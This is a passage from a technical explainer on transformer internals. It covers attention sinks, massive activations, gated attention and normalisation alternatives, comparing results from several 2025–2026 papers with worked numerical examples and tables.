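Take the values from the first worked example, (2, 0) for "The", (−1, 1) for "cat" and (0, −2) for "sat", and suppose that the head has nothing useful to add at "sat". Equal weights would add (0.33, −0.33), which is only noise to later layers. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ would add exactly zero, because the three values then cancel, but another text has other values and would need other weights. A start token, a marker that opens every text, offers a more general solution. Suppose its value is (0.02, 0) and its score is 4.6 higher than the others. It then receives about 97% of the weight and each word about 1%, so the update is

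$$0.97\,(0.02,0)+0.01\,(2,0)+0.01\,(-1,1)+0.01\,(0,-2)\approx(0.03,\,-0.01).$$

This update is about fifteen times shorter than the one from equal weights. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a single head trained to suppress its output under certain conditions. In the runs tested, training produced this kind of solution rather than values that cancel.

The start token in this example is an attention sink. MIT HAN Lab traces its work on sinks to a 2023 internship at Meta, which looked at how to handle conversations longer than a model's training texts. Sinks are very common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token on a typical prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies and describes similar patterns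 in image models. It adds that a sink must carry little information as well as receive high attention.

### A task that requires a sink

Yuval Ran-Milo's *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a softmax layer must form an attention sink to solve one particular task. Each sequence consists of a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark its type, and the rest hold its content, which is zero for the start token and random for the others. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens so far, excluding the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. For the sequence start, $a$, $b$, $t$, $c$, where $t$ is the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, $(a+b+t)/3$ and 0.

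The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible sequence. The first theorem covers a single layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every layer with a loss below $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{d,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{at every non-trigger position } d,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sequences. In other words, as the error goes to zero, the start token's share of the attention goes to one at all these positions.

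The proof shows that any other way of producing zeros would destroy information that the layer needs at the trigger. At its own position, the start token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value must be almost zero. Now suppose that at some non-trigger position the head gives an ordinary token a noticeable share of the attention, say 10%. Each token's contribution must be near zero by itself, rather than cancelling with the others, because the output must also be near zero in shorter sequences made from one or two of the same tokens, and removing tokens from a softmax never lowers the weights of those that remain. At a weight of 10%, a contribution near zero requires a value near zero.

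If this happens with more than negligible probability, the OV circuit must map a whole range of ordinary tokens to nearly zero. That range contains two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, with clearly different contents. Putting each before the same trigger gives the sequences start, $z$, $t$ and start, $z'$, $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger, $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, also clearly differ. But only the trigger's value is not close to zero, so both of the layer's outputs are nearly multiples of that one vector. One can choose $z$ and $z'$ to differ in a direction that no multiple of that vector can reproduce, so the layer makes a large error on at least one sequence.

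Ran-Milo proves much less for models with several layers. On almost every sequence with the trigger in the third position or later, at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions after the start token. The theorem does not specify which layer or position.

A third theorem replaces softmax with ReLU attention, with each weight divided by the number of positions after the start token. Let the score be 1 when the destination is the trigger and the source is any token but the start token, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each of the $n$ relevant tokens gets a weight of $1/n$, which gives the mean. Everywhere else all the weights are zero, so the output is zero and no sink is needed. Like softmax weights, these weights are never negative, so the comparison isolates the effect of requiring weights to sum to one. Differential attention does not isolate it, because it also allows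 negative weights. Ran-Milo also notes that the argument that softmax needs a sink still works if the weights don't sum to exactly one, as long as their sum stays above some positive constant and adding a token never raises another token's weight.

To test the theorems, Ran-Milo trained models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. The single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU model solved the task about as well with almost no attention on the start token. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads each, all four heads had strong sinks. In one with four layers of four heads each, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start token, though other heads had clear sinks.

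### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no value for $\eta$, so it cannot be used to predict how strong a model's sink must be at a given error. Its worst-case loss also penalizes spread-out attention more than the average loss used in ordinary training would, because random contents largely cancel when a head averages many of them.

The start token is also unusually convenient because it is always present, easy to recognise and empty. Many real models lack such a token but still form sinks. When Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters without a start token, 65% of the heads had a sink on whatever token came first. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text, and early layers can turn it into something close to an empty marker. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues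 (2024) found that its value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. When they used texts made of one repeated token, the share of the model's heads with a sink on the first token fell from 99% to zero. With identical tokens and Llama's way of encoding position, every position has the same vector, so no head can single out the first.

The most important assumption is that the layers contain only attention. With an MLP after the attention, and leaving normalisation aside, a model can solve the task without a sink. A head averages the ordinary tokens at every position and writes the average into dimensions of the residual stream that nothing else uses. The MLP then reads the trigger coordinate and subtracts the average everywhere except at the trigger, using pairs of ReLU units like those that corrected the signs in the Mess3 example. Two attention heads can also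 avoid a sink at the non-trigger positions. One head averages the ordinary tokens at every position. The other does the same with opposite values, except at the trigger, where it attends to the start token. Their outputs therefore cancel everywhere except at the trigger.

The theorem therefore applies to a head that must produce zero by itself, a requirement that a whole transformer can avoid. Ran-Milo's trained models with two heads per layer could have used cancellation but still formed sinks, which suggests that training favours sinks even when the architecture allows alternatives.

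### Heads that switch on and off

Some heads in language models behave much as the task requires. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

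Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B whose attention pattern depends on the kind of text. Its attention is spread over many tokens on GitHub code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. This result is better evidence than the attention pattern alone because it shows that the head contributes little when it attends to the sink.

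Guo and colleagues also studied how a sink develops. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character that came before the trigger. After any other character, it only needed to know which characters tend to follow that one. The head learned to copy, and the MLP learned which characters tend to follow which. At non-trigger positions the head's output could only make predictions worse, and two changes then reinforced each other. When the start token has a small value vector, attending to it does less harm than attending to other tokens, so training raises its attention score. As the start token receives more attention, what remains of its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks the vector. Both changes continued long after the model's predictions were nearly optimal.

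In a mathematical analysis of a simplified version, Guo and colleagues show that the loss can be minimized without a large score for the start token, if the start token's value exactly cancels the contribution of the others. They observe that trained models still end up with a large score. This may be because the analysis assumes that each character appears equally often in every sequence. In real sequences the counts vary, so one fixed value cannot cancel the others' contribution in all of them.

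### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for sinks. Each attention layer mixes an average over other tokens into a token's vector. Over many layers, this can make the vectors so alike that the network can no longer tell the tokens apart. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, so it avoids further mixing. On this account, a sink benefits the network as a whole, even if the head could have contributed something.

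One experiment changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. The change spread much more without the start token. However, removing the token may do more than increase mixing. In the same study, removing the start token from small models trained with a fixed one raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the Gemma comparison may be between a working network and a broken one.

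If this account is right, models with longer contexts and more layers should also have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths, though all the models had similar losses. However, a longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens for an idle head to avoid, so this result fits either explanation. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the start token more than 80% of their attention was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Gu and colleagues compared five other model families and found a clear increase with size in only one, Pythia.

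One-layer models can help separate the two explanations, because mixing cannot build up across layers in them. The one-layer models of Ran-Milo and of Guo and colleagues both formed strong sinks, so avoiding excessive mixing is not needed to explain why sinks form, though it may strengthen them in deep networks. The two explanations also overlap, since a head that does nothing does no mixing. Different sinks may also have different functions. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites research that distinguishes between sinks that let a head do nothing and sinks that broadcast information to other positions.

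### Letting the weights sum to less than one

If attention sinks form because the weights must sum to one, relaxing that constraint should remove them. Gu and colleagues tested this in Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. Their sigmoid models turn each score into a number between zero and one, independently of the other scores.

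| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights have to sum to one, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the rule. To count sinks in the unnormalized model, Gu and colleagues rescaled its weights afterwards. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

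The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, although its value vector was zero and so carried no information. When Gu and colleagues gave it a long, fixed value vector instead, almost no head used it and the sink returned to the first token. But the requirement that weights sum to one does not determine how many heads form sinks. With ordinary softmax, changing only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the share of heads with sinks between 15% and 41% among models with similar losses.

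A simpler change adds a term to the softmax denominator. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* credits Miller (2023) with the proposal to add one:

$$A_{d,s}=\frac{e^{\text{score}_{d,s}}}{1+\sum_{s'\le d}e^{\text{score}_{d,s'}}}.$$

This has the same effect as adding an invisible token with a score of zero and a value of zero. In the first worked example, the scores of −3 and −2 at "cat" give weights of 0.042 and 0.114, which add up to only 0.156. At "sat", where the scores were higher, the weights add up to 0.80. The head can now produce an output near zero by giving every token a low score.

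Replacing the one with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is a learned number, lets each head set its own threshold. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-\ln Z}},\qquad Z=\sum_{s'\le d}e^{\text{score}_{d,s'}}.$$

The factor $g$ works as a gate that opens when the scores are high enough. The open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card have such a learned number in every head, so a head can attend to no token at all. Because the formula already includes a sink, these models do not have to turn a token into one.

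*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a setting in which no token can serve as a sink. Each sequence contains one relevant token among noise tokens, and the layer must output the relevant token by averaging its heads' outputs. The relevant token contains a signal along a direction that varies between sequences. A head tuned to one direction is useful when the signal points that way, but when the signal is reversed, the head gives the relevant token a low score and copies noise instead.

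Sagitova and colleagues proved that when signals can occur in both orientations, the error of a softmax layer stays above a fixed level, no matter how the heads are trained. Multiplying each head by its own learned constant does not help, because the constant cannot depend on the sequence. With the extra term in the denominator, the error can approach zero as the signal grows stronger. In the in-context regression models, an unneeded head did no harm because its matrices could shrink to almost zero for every prompt. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, each head is needed for some sequences and has to switch off only for the others. Their model has a single layer and no output matrices, whereas a language model would have other ways to filter out the noise.

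### Gating the output of a head

A head can also keep weights that sum to one if something reduces its output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's average by a gate before the output matrix:

$$c_d=W_O\Big[\sigma(W_G x_d)\odot\sum_{s\le d}A_{d,s}\,W_V x_s\Big].$$

The matrix $W_G$ is learned, $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between zero and one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

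| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and dimension | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to each source's value | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close, its value depends on the destination position, and each head has its own gate. A head needs all three to switch off at some positions and not others, independently of the other heads. Sun and colleagues likewise found that gates removed sinks only if the gates depended on the current representation. This pattern strongly supports the idea that sinks let heads do nothing.

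The best gate lowers the loss by about 0.045. Sink removal cannot explain all of this gain, since the gate that never falls below 0.5 achieves almost half of the reduction in perplexity and leaves the sink nearly intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. Extra parameters are not the main reason, because using one gate number per head adds only 1.6 million parameters but reduces perplexity more than adding heads with 201 million parameters, which gave a perplexity of 5.953.

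Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied how the gate changes the heads' combined output. When many positions attend to the same sink, they all receive a multiple of the same vector, which creates a shared pattern across positions. The paper proves a formula for how much of such a pattern survives the gate, but the formula doesn't rule out the gate shrinking everything else just as much. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, only about 5% of the raw energy survived in patterns closely aligned with the sink, and about the same share survived in the others. After Kim and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance, the sink-aligned patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. The gate in this model therefore suppresses sinks more than other patterns, but the difference is modest compared with how much it shrinks the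 output overall.

Gating may also help models handle longer texts than they were trained on. Qiu and colleagues' gated and ungated models scored 79.8 and 79.5 on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the stretched encoding, but they did not test this separately from the gate's other effects. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that newer models use different architectures and much longer contexts than the models in these experiments.

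## Normalising the residual stream and the growth of extreme activations

In many language models, the token that serves as the attention sink also has a few very large entries in its residual vector. These massive activations, which Sun and colleagues call spikes, can be thousands of times larger than a typical entry, and in a given model they appear at the same few dimensions whatever the text. Normalisation rescales the vector before each block reads it, so no block receives a spike at its full size, but the rescaling also shrinks every other entry.

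### What one huge entry does to the others

Suppose two tokens have the residual vectors (1, 2, −1, 1) and (1, −2, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity is −0.71, on a scale from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Now suppose an earlier layer raises the first entry of both to 100.

| Residual vector | RMS | After RMSNorm with a gain of one |
|---|---|---|
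| (1, 2, −1, 1) | 1.32 | (0.76, 1.51, −0.76, 0.76) |
| (1, −2, 1, −1) | 1.32 | (0.76, −1.51, 0.76, −0.76) |
| (100, 2, −1, 1) | 50.0 | (2.00, 0.04, −0.02, 0.02) |
| (100, −2, 1, −1) | 50.0 | (2.00, −0.04, 0.02, −0.02) |

The last two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so the next block receives nearly identical inputs for the two tokens. Raising the entry further, to 1,000, would change little, because no entry of a normalised vector can exceed $\sqrt n$. This limit is 2 here and 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves more generally that massive activations necessarily compress a model's representations.

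### From an early spike to a constant key

Sun and colleagues traced how spikes lead to sinks in several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of two blocks each, the fourth block (the MLP of the second layer) writes the spike. Most later blocks add values hundreds of times smaller, so the spike stays in the residual stream until block 62, another MLP, writes nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

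The MLP can produce such large numbers because SwiGLU multiplies two lists entry by entry. For spike tokens, the non-linear function in SwiGLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged, so each output entry is a quadratic function of the normalised input $h$. In the spike dimensions, a single direction $s$ dominates this function:

$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $s$ has length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large number fixed by the weights. Since $h$ has length 64, the square reaches 4,096 when $h$ points exactly along $s$, but averages only 1 over random directions. The spike dimensions share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

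The first token attends only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Training can shape that map to turn the token's vector towards $s$. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, over 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first. Full stops and line breaks sometimes produce spikes too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

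Once a token has a spike, RMSNorm turns it into nearly the same vector as any other spike token (see the table above). Its keys are therefore almost constant and occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the other keys, so the first token gets a high score regardless of content.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested this link by holding the three spike dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the network, with random dimensions as a control. In Llama 3 8B, which uses RMSNorm and rotates its queries and keys, the sink depended on these dimensions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, it arose elsewhere. The architecture also does not determine which dimensions spike. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano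 and Saravanos (2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed and found no overlap among their three largest dimensions.

### Retraining with a different normalisation

To find which parts of the design are responsible, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that have a sink, by Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold, at any position in the first half of a 64-token text.

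| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with queries and keys normalised instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much a single block can write into the stream. DynamicTanh, which *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced as a faster substitute for normalisation, applies the same bounded function to each entry separately:

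$$\text{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i,$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, it turns (100, 2, −1, 1) into (1.00, 0.76, −0.46, 0.46). The spike no longer shrinks the other entries, so it cannot make different tokens look alike.

All three alternatives had much smaller spikes but similar perplexity and many sinks, so a model can form sinks without large spikes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found the same in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where DynamicTanh reduced the largest activations but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than before. Changing how a model combines layer outputs can have a similar effect. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* replaced the running sum over layers with a weighted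 selection of earlier outputs, and the mean largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9 while attention to the sink rose slightly.

Sinks and spikes also form without SwiGLU. With a plain two-layer MLP, Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio of 69.3% and spikes of 3,369. When they replaced every MLP with more attention, the spikes reached only 637 and built up over several layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), by contrast, found that removing the MLP left a spike that appeared in the middle layers but then faded, while removing only the RMSNorm before the MLP left the spike in place throughout.

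### Head size and context length

With 32 heads per layer, increasing the head size from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. However, larger heads also improved the models, and sinks tended to be more common whenever training went well. A fairer comparison holds the number of heads times their size constant. There, 512 heads of size 8 gave a sink ratio of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7, while 32 heads of size 128 gave 46.0% and 10.1. Head size therefore still seems to matter, although the model with larger heads was also better.

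Sinks also depended on which positions were included in the training loss. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, perplexity stayed at 10.1 but the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. With positions 2,048 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant ones. But the sink ratio covers only the first 64 positions, where these models had no training loss, so it does not show whether their heads form sinks at later positions. The largest activation in the first model was 38,470, ten times the baseline, so a huge spike does not guarantee sinks at the positions measured.

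### Spikes and the training signal

Making an already huge spike larger hardly changes the normalised vector, so the forward pass does not explain why spikes grow so large. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the explanation in the backward pass, which computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each activation and weight). Attention weights also carry gradients back from destinations to sources. If $g_d$ is the gradient at a head's output at position $d$, then the gradient at the value of source $s$ is

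$$\sum_{d\ge s}A_{d,s}\,g_d.$$

A sink receives a large weight from almost every later position, so it collects gradients from all of them. In the six models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

Normalisation offers a way to reduce it, because the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm is at most

$$\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

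times the gradient that arrives, where $g_i$ again stands for the gains. In the example with four entries, the spike raises the RMS from 1.32 to 50, so this limit falls by a factor of 38. On this account, a massive activation protects training from an excessive gradient at the sink.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a 0.3-billion-parameter model by weakening the gradients that reach short value vectors, without changing any formula in the forward pass. The trained model still had many sinks, but its massive activations were much smaller. This is strong evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, because an explanation based only on the forward pass would not predict any change.

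McClendon and colleagues add that the token's total size matters more than any single dimension. When they removed large dimensions one at a time, the gradient stayed almost exactly inversely proportional to the RMS, and removing the largest dimension changed the RMS by only about 5%. The architecture allows massive activations, but the optimiser's settings strongly affect their size. They found that the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay strength, so four times as much decay would roughly halve the peak.

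### Outliers that turn down the other dimensions

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe another kind of outlier, which they call a residual sink. Massive activations affect a few tokens, while a residual sink is a dimension with an unusually large value at nearly every token. The team, led by Alibaba's Qwen group, examined four open models:

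| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next, with gated attention | Weaker | None prominent, largest value 38.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss, with learned sinks | None on real tokens | None | Yes |

Residual sinks remain even in the two models whose attention does not need a token to act as a strong sink. Qiu and colleagues propose that these outliers let the network rescale the other dimensions. Suppose RMSNorm has a gain of almost zero for the first entry and one for the others. The vector (1, 2, −1, 1) then becomes about (0, 1.51, −0.76, 0.76), while (10, 2, −1, 1) becomes about (0, 0.39, −0.19, 0.19). The larger first entry shrinks the others to about a quarter of their size and keeps their proportions, and the small gain nearly removes the outlier from the next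 block's input. The network can therefore use one dimension to set the size of the rest, even though a block cannot receive the overall size of the residual vector.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the output's RMS is at most

$$g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain, $r$ is the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and the outlier's gain is at most $\epsilon$ times $g_{\max}$. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the square root is 0.87 at $r=0.5$ and 0.14 at $r=0.99$. The proof shows only that a network can rescale in this way. More direct evidence comes from a trained model with 24 billion parameters, in which dimension 304 was the residual sink. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed near one.

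The team then tried to remove outliers from a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
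| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh and gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| DynamicTanh with both kinds of gate | 53 | 1.969 |

Tight clipping made training diverge only when the attention had no gate, which suggests that the instability came mainly from heads that could no longer switch off in their usual way. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm, so a large weight can replace a large activation. GatedNorm multiplies each entry after RMSNorm by a number between zero and one that depends on the input, so the model can rescale without an outlier. Loss differences of a few thousandths could be noise, but GatedNorm also raised the 24-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. Outliers make activations harder to store with few bits, and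 GatedNorm kept its advantage after compression to four bits.

### Two results for DynamicTanh

The two papers disagree most clearly about how much DynamicTanh harms performance. Qiu and colleagues report a loss 0.259 higher than the baseline's, but the losses in their table differ by 0.252, and 0.259 is the difference from the model with gated attention. A gap of this size raises perplexity by almost 30%. Sun and colleagues found no harm to performance.

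| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Heads per layer and their size | 32 of size 128 | 8 of size 256 |
| Peak learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Peak learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Largest activation with DynamicTanh | 153 | 73 |
| Effect on perplexity | 10.1 to 10.0 | About 30% higher |

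The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates for DynamicTanh, and the plain version converged only at the lowest, so they compared it with a baseline trained at almost nine times that rate. Sun and colleagues used a low rate for both. A run with RMSNorm at 0.0005 would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues do not report one. Even if the learning rate explains the whole gap, the ability to train at a high rate is a real benefit of normalisation. Experience with DynamicTanh may also matter, since Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun worked on both the original DynamicTanh paper and the experiments with 7 billion parameters.

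The amount of data may also contribute. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million parameters on different amounts of text. With a million tokens, DynamicTanh prevented memorisation and lowered the validation loss by 27.3%, but with 118 million it raised the loss by 18.8%. Qiu and colleagues used about 60 tokens per parameter, and Sun and colleagues used about 14 (or 1.4, based on the training steps and batch size they list). That difference is consistent with Verma's results, but Verma found a large penalty at less than two tokens per parameter, so data cannot be the full explanation.

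Verma also found that Llama-style models with DynamicTanh failed to train in two of six runs, and traced the failures to its interaction with SwiGLU. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, likewise call DynamicTanh fragile in deep models. The good result in the 7-billion-parameter model shows that a transformer can work without RMSNorm in at least one set-up, but not that DynamicTanh is a dependable replacement.

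The papers conflict less about outliers than their conclusions suggest, since both teams reduced the largest activations substantially without a loss in quality. Sun and colleagues describe the co-occurrence of spikes and sinks as largely an architectural artifact, while Qiu and colleagues call rescaling by outliers essential for training. However, Sun and colleagues did not measure residual sinks, and their sandwich-norm models may still have used moderate outliers for rescaling, because rescaling depends on an outlier's size relative to the other entries rather than its absolute size.

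### Removing LayerNorm after training

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model trained with normalisation still needs it. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, they replaced the standard deviation of each token's vector with a fixed average. This makes the operation linear, so each block receives the vector's size as well as its direction. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so the team removed them one by one and fine-tuned after each step. The losses below are for held-out web text, and the comparison models had the same amount of fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place.

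| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Further fine-tuning did not close the gap. The models therefore have very little need for normalisation at inference, provided the weights can adapt to its removal. The result is weaker evidence about training, since gradients often exploded while the team was removing the LayerNorms. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), small models trained on children's stories could gradually phase out their internal normalisation, but removing the final normalisation layer made the logits grow rapidly unless an extra loss term controlled their scale.

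Removing LayerNorm also removed most of the extra length of the first token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, this length grew from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer. Part of the fine-tuning loss penalised uneven lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the reduction without this penalty too. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This is further evidence that sinks can occur without spikes, and it fits the finding that GPT-2's sinks do not depend on its spike dimensions.

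The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. Removing it from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy of the predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. Some neurons in the last MLP normally regulate confidence through LayerNorm. They change the size of the final residual vector, which makes LayerNorm shrink or enlarge all the logits together. Ablating these neurons increased the loss of the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. On a broader collection of texts, the XL model was so overconfident on a few sequences that its average loss reached 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's.

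### Necessary for a given architecture

A claim that sinks or spikes are necessary makes sense only for a stated architecture. Ran-Milo's sink theorem assumes softmax attention and restricts attention weights, not the size of any residual entry. The models with sandwich norm or DynamicTanh kept both softmax and their sinks, so they are compatible with the theorem even though their spikes shrank. Gated models are also compatible with it, because a gate changes the attention that the theorem describes. Clipping shows that a standard design without gates trains badly when it cannot form outliers. GatedNorm shows that a different design can rescale its activations with much smaller outliers.

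A spike can therefore be an artifact of pre-norm, in the sense that other designs work without it, and still serve a useful function in the models that have it. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, for example, argues that sinks and massive activations jointly prevent excessive mixing between tokens.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, treats the functional and artifact explanations as rival hypotheses and tests one version of the artifact view. This version holds that spikes arise because a single residual stream has to serve as both a workspace and the place where the answer accumulates. Vemula gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a second stream for the answer, which layers could add to but not erase. The larger model still developed an outlier in the answer stream. It was 7.0 times the size of the median dimension,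 compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function.

The experiment is evidence against the shared stream being the sole cause. But both streams still fed into RMSNorm and softmax attention, so the experiment leaves open whether those components create the need for an outlier. Vemula also trained a standard model with normalised queries and keys, which reduced the relative size to 6.8 and nearly removed the concentration on the first token. Its perplexity was about the same as the other models'.

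## Too few heads: lower bounds and computations shared between heads

If a task calls for more sets of attention weights than a layer has heads, the network must do the remaining computation elsewhere or share it between heads. Theorists have proved how such a shortage limits a single layer. It is much less certain whether heads in language models share computations because heads are scarce.

### XOR with one head and with two

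The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an attention layer without an MLP reads the two bits followed by a "?" and answers at the "?". It adds up the heads' outputs along one direction and answers 1 if the total is positive.

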